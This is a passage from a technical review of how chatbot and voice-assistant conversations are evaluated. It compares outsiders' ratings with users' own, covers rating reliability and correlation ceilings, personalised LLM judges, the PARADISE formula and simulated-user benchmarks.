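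The participants and outsiders also answered 18 questions about the chat as a whole. They agreed most on whether it had been unsatisfying (a correlation of 0.38) and least on whether it had been cooperative (0.07). A single good-or-bad impression accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers but only 48% in the participants' answers. Part of that gap comes from the method, because averaging five outsiders' answers smooths out their individual opinions and makes the answers look simpler than one participant's. Müller and Barroso Gstrein also found that one overall impression dominated ratings of conversations with recommendation systems.

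Komatani and colleagues also report that a program estimated outsiders' ratings from the recordings better than participants' own ratings, and that adding physiological signals improved its estimates of participants' ratings. This suggests that part of what participants felt was not visible on the video.

### Where outsiders came close to users

Two studies of voice systems reached much more favourable results. Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), in *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, worked on Amazon's Alexa and introduced a scheme called Response Quality. An annotator listens to the conversation and rates each of Alexa's responses on a scale tied to the request:

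1. Alexa did not understand the request.
2. It understood but did nothing to satisfy it.
3. It satisfied the request partly, or explained how the user could get it done.
4. It satisfied the request but with extra information or extra turns.
5. It satisfied the request completely and efficiently.

To test the scheme, eight users tried to achieve 30 goals set by the researchers. For 15 of the goals, they rated each of Alexa's responses from 1 to 5. Three annotators' average ratings for 950 responses had a correlation of 0.76 with the users' ratings.

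Two features of the design helped. The researchers had set the goals and the requests were explicit, so the annotators had little to guess. The researchers also told the annotators to use what the user did next. If a user says "play the latest hits" and then repeats the request in other words, the first response probably failed. By contrast, the annotators in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* rated each point in a conversation before the user's next message. The study also had just eight users, so it provides little evidence of how the scheme would work for people with very different tastes.

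Bodigutla and colleagues compared their scheme, Response Quality, with an older one called Interaction Quality, in which annotators judge how well the whole conversation has gone up to each point. Interaction Quality ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with users' own, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another (0.20, against 0.94 for Response Quality). The researchers blamed conversations that jump between subjects, for instance from music to the calendar, because it is unclear how much an earlier failure should still count. The comparison was not entirely fair, because it used the other 15 goals, for which users had also rated the whole conversation so far, which is harder than rating the latest response.

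Interaction Quality had done much better on the kind of system it was designed for. Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013), in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, analysed 128 calls that 38 people made to a telephone service for bus times. The callers rated each of the 2,897 exchanges themselves, and "experts", advanced students of computer science and engineering, rated the recordings. The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.5. Ultes and colleagues recommended using expert ratings instead of user ratings in general, because asking callers to rate every exchange makes calls longer, costs money and annoys them.

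The rating procedure helped raise the 0.66 correlation. Every call started at 5, because nothing could have gone wrong yet, and the ratings could only stay there or drop. Suppose a caller and an expert both lower their ratings after every failure, but the caller drops from 5 to 2 and the expert from 5 to 4. Their ratings will correlate strongly within the call, even though they disagree about how bad it was.

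In the same paper, Ultes and colleagues trained five programs to predict the callers' exact ratings, once using the callers' own ratings and once using the experts'. Programs trained on expert ratings predicted 34% to 35% correctly, averaged over the five grades, where guessing would give 20%. The best program trained on callers' ratings predicted 50% correctly. Yet the two kinds of training ranked exchanges about equally well. Expert ratings therefore showed fairly well which moments were worse than others, but were a poor guide to how satisfied the caller was.

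### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies compare users' ratings of conversations with those of outside readers. The closest from 2025, *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, uses social media posts instead of conversations. People labelled the emotions in their own posts, and outside readers labelled the same posts. Agreement between writers and readers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models did better than the human readers on most emotions, but readers from the same social group as the writer did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity. A shared background may therefore help readers infer some of what a text leaves out.

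In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, 90 users rated 6,474 replies from 1 to 5 in their own Chinese-language conversations with assistants. They were planning recipes, gifts, trips or how to learn a skill. The study had no human outside readers, but the researchers tested several LLM judges that were not given the user's past ratings and so were in effect outside readers. The Spearman correlations between these judges' ratings and the users' ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.16. A judge given a summary of how the same user had rated replies in other tasks reached 0.37.

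That improvement calls for caution because a much simpler method, which reused the score from the same user's most similar past exchange, reached 0.35 without judging the reply at all. Some users rate generously and others harshly, so knowing who is rating helps a lot when ratings from 90 people are pooled. The judge with the summary had a clearer advantage at finding dissatisfied users. Its F1 score, which combines the share of dissatisfying replies it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.37, compared with 0.24 for the simple method and 0.17 to 0.30 for the judges without the summary. These scores are all low, and the researchers present their judge as a way to screen models before recruiting people, not as a replacement for them.

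The contrast with GPT-4's 0.58 on role-played chats fits the explanation above, because telling a good chatbot from a bad one is much easier than predicting which of several decent replies a particular person will like.

Researchers still validate LLM judges against outside readers. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two annotators judged each of 175 pairs of conversations on the user's behalf and could call a tie. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.19) and with two LLM judges 59.0% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement with the judges came from ties, which the annotators called in 22% of their ratings and one of the judges in under 1%. If human readers cannot agree on what the user would prefer, a judge's agreement with them is weak evidence that it can identify the user's preference.

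### When outside ratings are enough

The studies that report a correlation with users' ratings differ in what the outsiders had to go on and in the kind of conversation.

| Study | Conversations | What the outsiders had | Unit rated | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodigutla and colleagues, Response Quality | Alexa, set goals | Audio, including the user's next request | Single response | 0.76 |
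| Ultes and colleagues | Bus information by phone | Audio | Exchange | 0.66 |
| Komatani and colleagues | Free conversation | Video | Exchange | 0.43 |
| Svikhnushina and Pu | Role-played emotional chats | Text | Whole chat | 0.32 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues, Interaction Quality | Alexa, set goals | Audio | Conversation so far | 0.32 |

The amount of information the outsiders had does not explain the ranking, since those with video did worse than two of the groups with audio alone. The kind of conversation seems to matter more. If someone asks for the next bus and the system misunderstands three times, any listener can tell that it went badly, but it is much harder to tell whether someone enjoyed a chat about travel. The question put to the outsiders also matters. For the same kind of Alexa conversation, the figure was 0.76 when they rated one response at a time and 0.32 when they rated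 the conversation so far.

Outside ratings are a reasonable substitute when the user has made a clear request and raters can hear or read the outcome. They also work for choosing between systems that differ noticeably in quality. Outsiders may judge some properties of the text better than users do, such as whether a chatbot contradicted itself. Finch and colleagues found that outside groups agreed best with one another on that kind of question, and suggest that people are more objective when they haven't taken part in the conversation.

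Outside readers' ratings are a poor way to find the individual users who were unhappy, or to estimate how many there were. In most of the large disagreements between outside readers and users in the search study, the outside readers were too generous, so a company that relied on such ratings could underestimate how many of its users are dissatisfied. Outside readers are also least reliable on length, speed and tone, which a developer can change easily and would most want to get right.

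For those who must use outsiders, Chu and colleagues recommend two or three grades instead of five, ratings of single replies instead of whole conversations, and written reasons from every annotator. In their study, outsiders' ratings matched users' ratings slightly more often on single replies (39%) than on whole conversations (33%) before any revision. They also found that users' decisions to continue or stop a conversation improve predictions based on outsiders' ratings.

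Developers can also compare outsiders' ratings with those of a small sample of real users. If 100 users each rate one conversation and outsiders rate the same 100, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.55. That is too wide to compare two similar groups of annotators, but narrow enough to tell whether a system is more like Alexa with set goals, where the correlation was 0.76, or the role-played chats, where it was 0.32.

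## Differences between users, noise in ratings and the limits of a correlation

A metric may have a correlation of 0.3 with users' ratings because the metric is poor, because the ratings are so noisy that no metric could do much better, or because users want such different things that no single score for a reply could suit them all. The right explanation depends on what goes into a rating.

### What goes into a rating

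Suppose the customer who wanted to return the shoes rates the chatbot 2 out of 5, while the company's chats get an average rating of 4. The two-point gap could have four sources:

- Quality: most people would have rated this chat 1 point below average.
- Strictness: this customer rates everything 0.5 points lower than other people do.
- Own standards: this customer especially hates waiting, which costs another point.
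- Chance: the customer happens to be in a good mood, which adds 0.5 points.

The rating is then 4 − 1 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 2. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) splits the variance of a set of ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) into the same four parts.

Raters can differ a lot in how strict they are. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), people rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some people gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and others did so in up to 81%.

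Personal standards are harder to separate from chance, because the same person has to rate the same thing twice. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, knew of no public dataset with such repeated ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected a few. Ten people chose between pairs of replies to the same request and judged the same pairs again three days later, for 75 repeated comparisons in total. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, while random choice would give at most 50%. The figure was 74% when they had first rated one reply much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better.

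Some of the disagreement between people lasts, though. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), each person rated 30 emotional scenarios. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two halves and measured how their ratings differed from the average in each half. These differences had a correlation of 0.66 between the halves, so they were mostly stable. They could reflect how strictly people rate as well as their taste.

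### How reliable a rating of satisfaction is

Reliability is the share of variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things people rate. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues measured it for conversations in which one person recommends films to another. They recruited 124 crowdworkers, dropped seven who failed quality checks and kept 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations, about five for each. The workers took the perspective of the person looking for a film and rated 18 qualities from 1 to 5.

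For a single rater, the reliability is:

reliability = V(conversations) / (V(conversations) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V stands for variance. V(raters) is the variance due to differences in raters' strictness, and V(rest) combines the raters' own standards with chance. For satisfaction, the result was 0.30, so 70% of the variance did not come from differences between conversations. Averaging the ratings of k people divides V(raters) and V(rest) by k. With about five raters, the reliability was 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/5.14), or 0.69. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters.

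Ratings of accuracy were as reliable as ratings of satisfaction, but those of social qualities were less reliable. The reliability of a single rating was 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed.

A simpler model, which left out the raters' strictness, gave a reliability of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute the zeros to differences in strictness, but a failure to fit the simpler model to the data is more likely. The formula above also counts strictness as noise, so the two models should give similar results for a single rater. Krippendorff's alpha, which doesn't correct for strictness either, was 0.28 for satisfaction.

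Ratings of different qualities were also correlated. Satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use the system and to buy something formed one tight group. Accuracy, usefulness and ease of use formed another, which overlapped with the first. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the answers to separate questions. It weakens the evidence for any metric tested on such ratings, because a metric that detects only accurate recommendations would also correlate with satisfaction ratings.

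Outside readers rated all 18 qualities after reading conversations between two people about films. The figures measure how consistently outsiders estimate satisfaction and may not hold for users.

### The highest correlation a metric can reach

Noise in the ratings limits how well even a perfect metric can do. Let T be the true quality of a conversation and E the noise in its rating, so that the rating is Y = T + E. Suppose that the noise is unrelated to the quality and that a perfect metric gives exactly T. The covariance of T and Y is then just the variance of T, because E adds nothing to it. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

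correlation = V(T) / (√V(T) × √V(Y)) = √(V(T) / V(Y)) = √reliability

For the film conversations, the ceiling on a metric's correlation with the ratings is √0.30, or 0.55, with one rater and √0.69, or 0.83, with five. A correlation of 0.40 with one person's ratings therefore understates how well the metric tracks true quality. Its correlation with true quality would be 0.40/0.55, or 0.73, and its correlation with the average of five ratings would be 0.73 × 0.83, or 0.61. The metric would seem to improve by half even though only the number of raters had changed.

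A metric can correlate with the average rating as well as a single human rater does and still be far below the ceiling. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) makes this distinction for ratings of fluency in a second language. The average of 80 trained raters had a reliability of 0.98, so the ceiling was 0.99. The expected correlation between one rater and that average is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60. The measured correlation was 0.62. For the film conversations, the same calculation gives √(0.30 × 0.69), or 0.45, so a metric with a correlation of 0.5 would do better than a typical outside reader and still be far below the ceiling of 0.83.

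In real datasets, the number of ratings and the amount of disagreement vary from item to item. Cumlin derived a version of the ceiling for such data. It estimates the noise in each item's average rating by dividing the variance of the item's ratings by their number. Subtracting the mean of these estimates from the variance of the average ratings gives an estimate of V(T).

If the formula is right, the squared ceiling should equal the correlation between two groups' average ratings of the same items. Cumlin tested this by splitting the raters in each of four datasets in half. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80 for one set of speech clips, 0.73 for films and 0.50 for music. For a second set of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.26 and the actual correlation was 0.30.

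The ceiling can show how much of a poor result comes from the metric rather than from noise in the ratings. A program that predicts the quality of speech recordings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings overall, but only 0.39 on recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was also lower for those recordings, at 0.70 instead of 0.95. Noisier ratings therefore explain part of the drop, but the program still fell well short of the ceiling.

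### When disagreement is not noise

These calculations treat everything that raters don't share as noise. Cumlin's examples include personal taste and the time since the rater's last meal. This makes sense when a developer wants to know what people in general think of a speech recording, but a user's taste is part of that user's satisfaction. The person who wanted a shorter Instagram bio was dissatisfied, even if ten other people would have been happy with the one they got.

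*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates raters' errors from differences in how they interpret an item. This distinction changes the highest correlation a metric can reach with users' ratings, because a metric can in principle learn about strictness and taste. Suppose that quality accounts for 30% of the variance in users' ratings, strictness for 20%, users' own standards for 30% and chance for 20%, and that these parts are independent.

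| What the metric can take into account | Share of variance it could explain | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 30% | 0.55 |
| The conversation and the user's strictness | 50% | 0.71 |
| The conversation, the user's strictness and the user's standards | 80% | 0.89 |

Random variation in users' ratings is the only factor that limits how well every metric can predict them. Researchers who study recommendation systems call this limit the magic barrier, and *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) models how the variability of people's own ratings creates it. To measure it for conversations, researchers would have to ask users to rate the same conversation twice, but users may remember their first rating or have since found out that the advice was wrong.

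Researchers can remove the effect of a rater's strictness without a second rating if each person rates several conversations. Ji and colleagues had each crowdworker chat with six chatbots, then subtracted the worker's average rating from each rating and divided by the spread of that worker's ratings. But most users of a real system rate one conversation at most, so nobody can tell whether a low rating came from a strict user or a bad conversation.

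Users and experts can rate the same conversation differently. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, a chatbot that won a 2018 competition for Alexa. After each conversation, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again. Customers gave a 5 to 44% of the conversations, but an expert who read 50 of those gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

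Two experts then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair after which they thought a user would be more likely to come back. Their choices conflicted with the users' ratings in about a third of pairs. Conflicts were most common when the two ratings were one point apart (45% of pairs) and fell to 16% when they were four points apart.

Liang and colleagues concluded that the users' ratings were extremely noisy. They trained a metric that filters out suspect ratings, and it agreed with the experts' choices 89.2% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how well the metric predicts users' own judgments, because the experts were outsiders, and the previous section showed how often outsiders misjudge users. Some of the ratings that looked like noise may have come from people who really did want to talk to the chatbot again.

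### Judges that know the user

A better way to handle differences between users is to give the metric information about each user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* tested this on the 90 users and 6,474 rated replies described in the previous section. The judge given a summary of the user's past ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 with the users' ratings. Reusing the user's most similar past score gave a correlation of 0.33, and the five LLM judges that had no information about the user had correlations of 0.13 to 0.21.

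Part of that gain may come only from identifying lenient raters, and the effect can be large. Suppose one user rates four replies 5, 4, 5 and 4, and another rates four replies 3, 2, 3 and 2. If a program always predicts 4.5 for the first user and 2.5 for the second, its predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the eight ratings, even though it cannot tell either user's better replies from the worse ones.

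If differences between users account for a share b of the variance in ratings, predicting each user's average rating gives a correlation of √b. A share of 13% would be enough to match the best judge's correlation of 0.36.

The researchers also tested versions of the judge on 20 of the users, who had rated 1,594 replies.

| Version of the judge | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.14 |
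| Summary of the user's past ratings | 0.30 |
| Summary, with scores shifted to match the user's past average | 0.35 |

The shift adds the same amount to all of a user's scores for one kind of task, such as planning a trip, and then rounds them. It contains no information about which replies were better, so the gain from 0.30 to 0.35, about a quarter of the total, comes from strictness alone. The true share is probably larger, because the summary also contains the user's average score and how often the user gave each score. The researchers define a correlation that first subtracts each user's average, which would settle the question, but report no results for it.

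The summary also describes what made the user rate a reply 3 instead of 4, or 4 instead of 5, which may explain why the judge was better at finding dissatisfying replies. But its F1 score of 0.37 is only a little higher than a program would get by flagging every reply as dissatisfying. In the full collection, users gave 1,261 of 8,060 replies a 3 or less, so such a program would be right about 16% of the time and catch every dissatisfying reply, for an F1 score of about 0.27. That is as good as or better than four of the five judges without the summary.

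With the summary and a more elaborate adjustment for strictness, the correlation on the 20 users rose from 0.34 with Qwen3-8B, the small model used in the main tests, to 0.42 with GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Many participants were students and all the tasks involved planning, so the figures may differ for other people and uses.

### Users whose ratings differ from the majority's

A metric trained on everyone's ratings learns mostly from the largest group. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studied 1,300 conversations in which one person gave another emotional support. The person seeking help rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5 after every two messages. The paper defined the majority as users who gave a 4 or 5 more than 60% of the time. The remaining users, in 18.6% of conversations,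 were the minority.

This definition places people in the minority because they gave low ratings, whether or not they wanted something unusual. Fu and colleagues argue that the groups' preferences differ too. Minority users gave high ratings to 44% of emotional messages, such as reassurance, and 33% of practical ones, such as suggestions, compared with 94% and 91% for majority users.

The odds of a high rating were about 1.6 times as high for emotional messages as for practical ones in both groups (0.79 against 0.49 in the minority, 15.7 against 10.1 in the majority). The gap in percentage points was larger in the minority, at 11 points instead of 3, but the majority's ratings were already close to 100%, which left little room for a larger gap. The data are therefore compatible with two groups that have the same taste and differ only in strictness, or in how well their supporters helped them.

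The groups still matter for prediction. Before the users were separated, the best version of Fu and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 0.29 for low ratings in the minority. They then trained two models and assigned each user to the one for which the user's conversation was less surprising. The F1 score for low ratings rose to 0.80 in the minority, who were often dissatisfied, but fell from 0.21 to 0.08 in the majority, who were generally satisfied and gave few low ratings.

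These results come from the validation data, which the researchers also used to choose the best round of training. The gains in their final system were smaller. Its best F1 score for low ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4.1 mini with a simple prompt and no training, although the final system was much better at recognising high ratings.

### What averages by system can prove

Averaging by system raises a metric's correlation with ratings, as the first section showed, and it also evens out differences between strict and lenient users. A simple model shows how large the rise can be.

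Suppose that the quality of many chatbots has a variance of 1. Across conversations with the same chatbot, users' ratings have a variance of 9, and so do the metric's scores, but the ratings and scores are unrelated. The metric can therefore detect which chatbots are better, but not which of a chatbot's conversations went well. With n conversations per chatbot, the correlation between the chatbots' average ratings and average scores is 1 / (1 + 9/n).

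| Conversations per chatbot | Correlation between the averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

A high correlation between averages proves little when there are few systems. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, it has to exceed 0.95 with four chatbots and 0.63 with ten. A metric that ranked four chatbots at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right. If 23 metrics, the number Yeh and colleagues compared, each ranked the four chatbots independently at random, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got the order exactly right.

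Correlations between metrics and human ratings are also uncertain in research on summaries. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level correlation of ROUGE-2, a word-overlap score, so the metric could be useless or very good. The researchers narrowed such intervals by averaging each system's metric scores over the whole test set instead of only the summaries that people had rated, which takes little extra effort.

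With many ratings, by contrast, even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant. With 6,474 independent ratings, a correlation of 0.025 would be significant. Ji and colleagues point out that significance here only means that the correlation is probably not exactly zero.

### Is correlation the right test?

Mehri and colleagues, reporting on a 2021 workshop on dialogue evaluation, argue that correlation with human ratings may not be enough to judge a metric. Human studies often have too few participants and poorly define what they measure, so the metric with the highest correlation may not be the best one, though they note that nobody had yet shown this happening. A low correlation can also mean that the metric measured different qualities from those the raters judged, and the correlation alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

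They suggest three alternatives. Researchers could test whether a metric ranks replies to the same message in the same order as people do. They could develop personalised metrics from individual users' preferences, as the benchmark with 90 users later did. Or they could compare metrics with what the conversation achieved, such as the improvement in students' test results for a tutoring system, or how often people follow the recommendations for a recommendation system.

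Comparisons between metrics are also hard to trust because researchers test them in different ways. *The illusion of a perfect metric* found that studies differed in their tasks, types of correlation, significance tests and the quality of their human ratings.

Another option is to measure how useful a metric is for a particular purpose. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) scores metrics by how many human ratings they make unnecessary. Suppose a company wants to estimate its users' average satisfaction. It collects ratings from 100 users and calculates the metric for their conversations and thousands of others. It then uses the 100 ratings to correct for the metric's average error. If the metric has a correlation r with users' ratings, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 100/(1 − r²) ratings alone.

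For a correlation of 0.21, the best result for a judge given no information about the user, this is 105 ratings. For 0.36 it is 115, and for 0.9 it would be 526. Correlations that sound respectable can therefore save a company very little work. This method still needs some user ratings, but it doesn't require the metric's scores to be right.

### Comparisons instead of ratings

A person who chooses between two replies doesn't need to decide what a rating of 4 means, so how strictly they rate doesn't affect the choice. Liang and colleagues' two experts agreed closely on their comparisons, with a kappa of 0.83. Amazon's Alexa team found that users who gave several conversations the same rating could still put them in a clear order. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each person's ranking from comparisons had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's ranking, compared with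 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings from ratings.

But comparisons are not always more informative than ratings. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022) tested how many real differences between four chatbots each method could detect, using 32 conversations per chatbot for the ratings and 32 pairs of conversations for each comparison of two chatbots. Ratings detected more differences for most qualities. A choice between two conversations shows which one is better but not by how much, so detecting a difference can take more comparisons.

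When the judge is a language model, comparing replies can itself introduce errors. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that judges were more biased toward assertive, wordy or flattering replies when they compared two replies than when they scored each one separately. They also rarely called a tie, even when the replies were equally good.

People's comparisons are noisy too, as the choices that changed within three days showed. Comparing whole conversations is also rarely practical, because a customer returning a pair of shoes will not repeat the process to try a second chatbot.

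## Predicting ratings from task success and dialogue costs

PARADISE, a 1997 model, was the first well-known formula for predicting users' ratings from task success and dialogue costs such as time. Developers of today's AI agents still measure task success in much the same way, but they usually leave out the ratings.

### The PARADISE formula

In *PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) started from an earlier comparison of two telephone services for train times. One service asked callers to confirm each detail. The other put its guess at what the caller had said into the next question, so a caller leaving from Torino might be asked about the train from Merano. The first service completed more tasks, but its calls were about twice as long. The researchers who compared them had no way to tell which difference mattered more.

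Walker and colleagues let callers' ratings decide. Their formula is:

performance = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Task success is measured by κ, the chance-corrected agreement from the section on LLM judges. Each test call has a key with the correct details, such as Torino, Milano, evening and 8 p.m., and κ measures how well the details exchanged in the call match it. In Walker and colleagues' example, the agreement expected by chance is 0.079, so a call with one of four details right has a κ of (0.25 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079), or 0.19.

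The costs, c₁, c₂ and so on, are things a caller would want less of, such as utterances used to repair a misunderstanding. N standardises each measurement by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts κ, seconds and utterances on the same scale.

To set the weights α, w₁, w₂ and so on, researchers have people make calls and rate their satisfaction, then use linear regression to find the values that minimise the squared differences between the formula's results and the standardised ratings. Developers can use the fitted formula to predict the ratings of new calls without surveying the callers.

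Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with 16 invented calls, rated from 1 to 6. The regression gave κ a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. It dropped the total number of utterances, which correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs and so added almost nothing to the prediction. The table applies the formula to three of the calls, rounding only at the end.

| Call | κ | N(κ) | Repair utterances | N(repairs) | Performance | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
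|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | −1.47 | 1.43 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Laborious success | 1 | 0.73 | 30 | 0.93 | −0.44 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Failure | 0.19 | −1.60 | 18 | −0.04 | −0.61 | 1.6 | 2 |

For the failed call, performance is 0.40 × (−1.60) − 0.78 × (−0.04), or −0.61. Multiplying this by the standard deviation of the ratings (1.84) and adding their mean (2.75) gives a predicted rating of 1.6. The quick call has half a repair because one utterance both corrected the departure city and gave the time of day.

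The caller who succeeded after a laborious dialogue gave the same rating as the caller who failed, so a developer who recorded only success would have missed why the first caller was unhappy. The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in the 16 ratings, but Walker and colleagues made up the data, so that figure doesn't show how well the formula would predict real callers' ratings.

### How the formula did on real calls

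According to the 2019 survey by Deriu and colleagues, Walker and others applied PARADISE in 2000 to 544 real dialogues with three systems. One system read out emails, another dialled numbers and handled messages, and the third gave train times.

| Source of the weights | Tested on | Variation in ratings explained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all the calls | The other 10% | 50% |
| Email system | Train system | 55% |
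| Email system | Dialling system | 36% |
| New users | Experienced users of the dialling system | 4% |

Explaining 50% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, which is better than almost any result for single conversations in the earlier sections. The weights also worked fairly well on new systems. They failed on experienced users, perhaps because those users had different expectations. A later study found that PARADISE predicted individual users' ratings poorly.

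In several studies, the best predictor of user ratings was how accurately the system recognised speech. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, suspected that recognition errors were hiding the effects of other factors, so they had a person replace the speech recogniser in a weather information service. The person also decided how the service should respond in one experiment with 76 users, while software made those decisions in another with 68 users.

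When callers ran the conversation, satisfaction fell mainly as they learned more often that the information they wanted was unavailable. When the software ran it, satisfaction fell as the conversation took longer and as a larger share of moves went to checking earlier information, and it rose slightly with κ. The two formulas explained 58% and 26% of the variation in satisfaction, respectively, and shared no predictors.

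Hajdinjak and Mihelič's explanation is that the software was better at steering callers towards information that existed. Chance may also have contributed, since they chose the predictors from 25 candidates using the ratings of about 70 people. Before they removed roughly 10% of the data as outliers, the formulas explained only 44% and 18% of the variation in ratings. Almost every call succeeded, with average κ values of 0.94 and 0.98, so success varied too little to explain much.

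The survey was another weak point. Its eight questions covered topics such as how clear the voice was, the pace and whether the person would use the system regularly, and researchers added up the answers. Critics had objected in 2000 that a sum makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. In the experiment where a person ran the conversation, the measurements explained less than 10% of the variation in whether people would use the system again.

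Walker and colleagues warned against applying one system's weights to other systems or tasks without further testing. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers were by then using PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

### Success as the user sees it

A caller who is told that a train leaves at 8 p.m. has no answer key to check the time against. If the time is wrong, κ falls, but the caller may hang up satisfied and learn of the error only at the station. A rating given right after the call can therefore depend only on whether the caller believes the task succeeded, which is why perceived success can predict ratings better than measured success.

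Measured task success can also differ from users' own judgment of success. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that κ, their measure of task success, gives a system the same credit for finding a slow local train as for finding an express. Deriu and colleagues add that people in laboratory studies sometimes forget their assigned goal and misjudge whether they achieved it.

Perceived success may owe some of its advantage to a halo effect, because the same person reports both success and satisfaction. The evidence from Hajdinjak and Mihelič is mixed. When a person ran the conversation, whether callers thought they had completed their first task helped to predict a shorter satisfaction score, but κ did not. When the software ran it, the reverse was true.

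Correlations also depend on when people rate their satisfaction. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) analysed 90 usability tests. Usability measures had correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 with one another when people rated their satisfaction with each task, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when they rated the whole test.

Task success is also much easier to predict than a user's rating. In a 2010 study that Deriu and colleagues describe, a program predicted both using only the sequence of moves in a dialogue, such as questions and confirmations. It was right about task success 94.7% of the time, but about the rating only 34.4% of the time.

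### Interaction Quality, a score for every exchange

PARADISE is normally used to score a call after it ends, which is too late to help the caller. Interaction Quality, which Schmitt and Ultes proposed in 2015, produces a score after every exchange, so a service could transfer a struggling caller to a person. The score is based on expert ratings, and the section on outside readers covered how well those match users' own.

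In this method, several experts first rate each exchange in a set of recorded calls. A program then extracts measurements from the system's logs, such as the speech recogniser's confidence scores. Finally, a statistical model learns to predict the median expert rating for each exchange from those measurements, so it can rate new exchanges without experts.

Deriu and colleagues report Spearman correlations between the model's predictions and three kinds of rating. The calls went to a bus information service.

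| Measurements used | Experts, calls from the public | Experts, laboratory calls | Users themselves, laboratory calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser only | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Everything in the logs | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Logs, emotions, and user details such as age | – | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The model predicted experts' ratings better than users' ratings, even when it was trained on users' ratings. Adding information about the user improved predictions of users' ratings more than experts' ratings, which fits the earlier finding that part of a rating reflects the rater. Most of the model's predictive power came from speech recogniser signals. A modern assistant that people type to has no such signals, and its mistakes are more often fluent answers to the wrong question.

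### Which qualities go with satisfaction

Siro and colleagues asked which qualities of a conversation are associated with a good overall impression, using the 40 film recommendation dialogues described in the section on outside readers. The crowdworkers rated the relevance and interestingness of single replies, and four other qualities of whole dialogues.

| Quality | Pearson correlation with overall impression |
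|---|---|
| Arousing interest in an unfamiliar film | 0.83 |
| Task completion (the person accepted a suggestion) | 0.83 |
| Understanding the request | 0.79 |
| Efficiency (a good suggestion within three exchanges) | 0.57 |
| Relevance of a single reply | 0.56 |
| Interestingness of a single reply | 0.36 |

Relevance and task completion together explained 76% of the variation in overall impression, and adding the other four qualities raised this to 84%. Efficiency mattered less than the PARADISE approach would suggest. The crowdworkers were satisfied with 64% of the inefficient dialogues, often because the person eventually got a good suggestion. About a tenth of their comments mentioned this.

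The same crowdworkers rated both the individual qualities and the overall impression, so a halo effect probably inflates all of these figures. The raters also took no part in the conversations, and the recommender was a person, not a dialogue system. The ranking of the qualities is more useful than the correlations, but it may apply only to tasks like choosing a film, where people enjoy being talked into something new, and not to tasks like returning shoes.

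### Tests with simulated customers

Developers now often test AI agents with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. One well-known example, τ-bench, has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The simulated user gets written instructions, such as which item to return, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The agent passes if its replies contain the required information and the database ends up exactly as expected.

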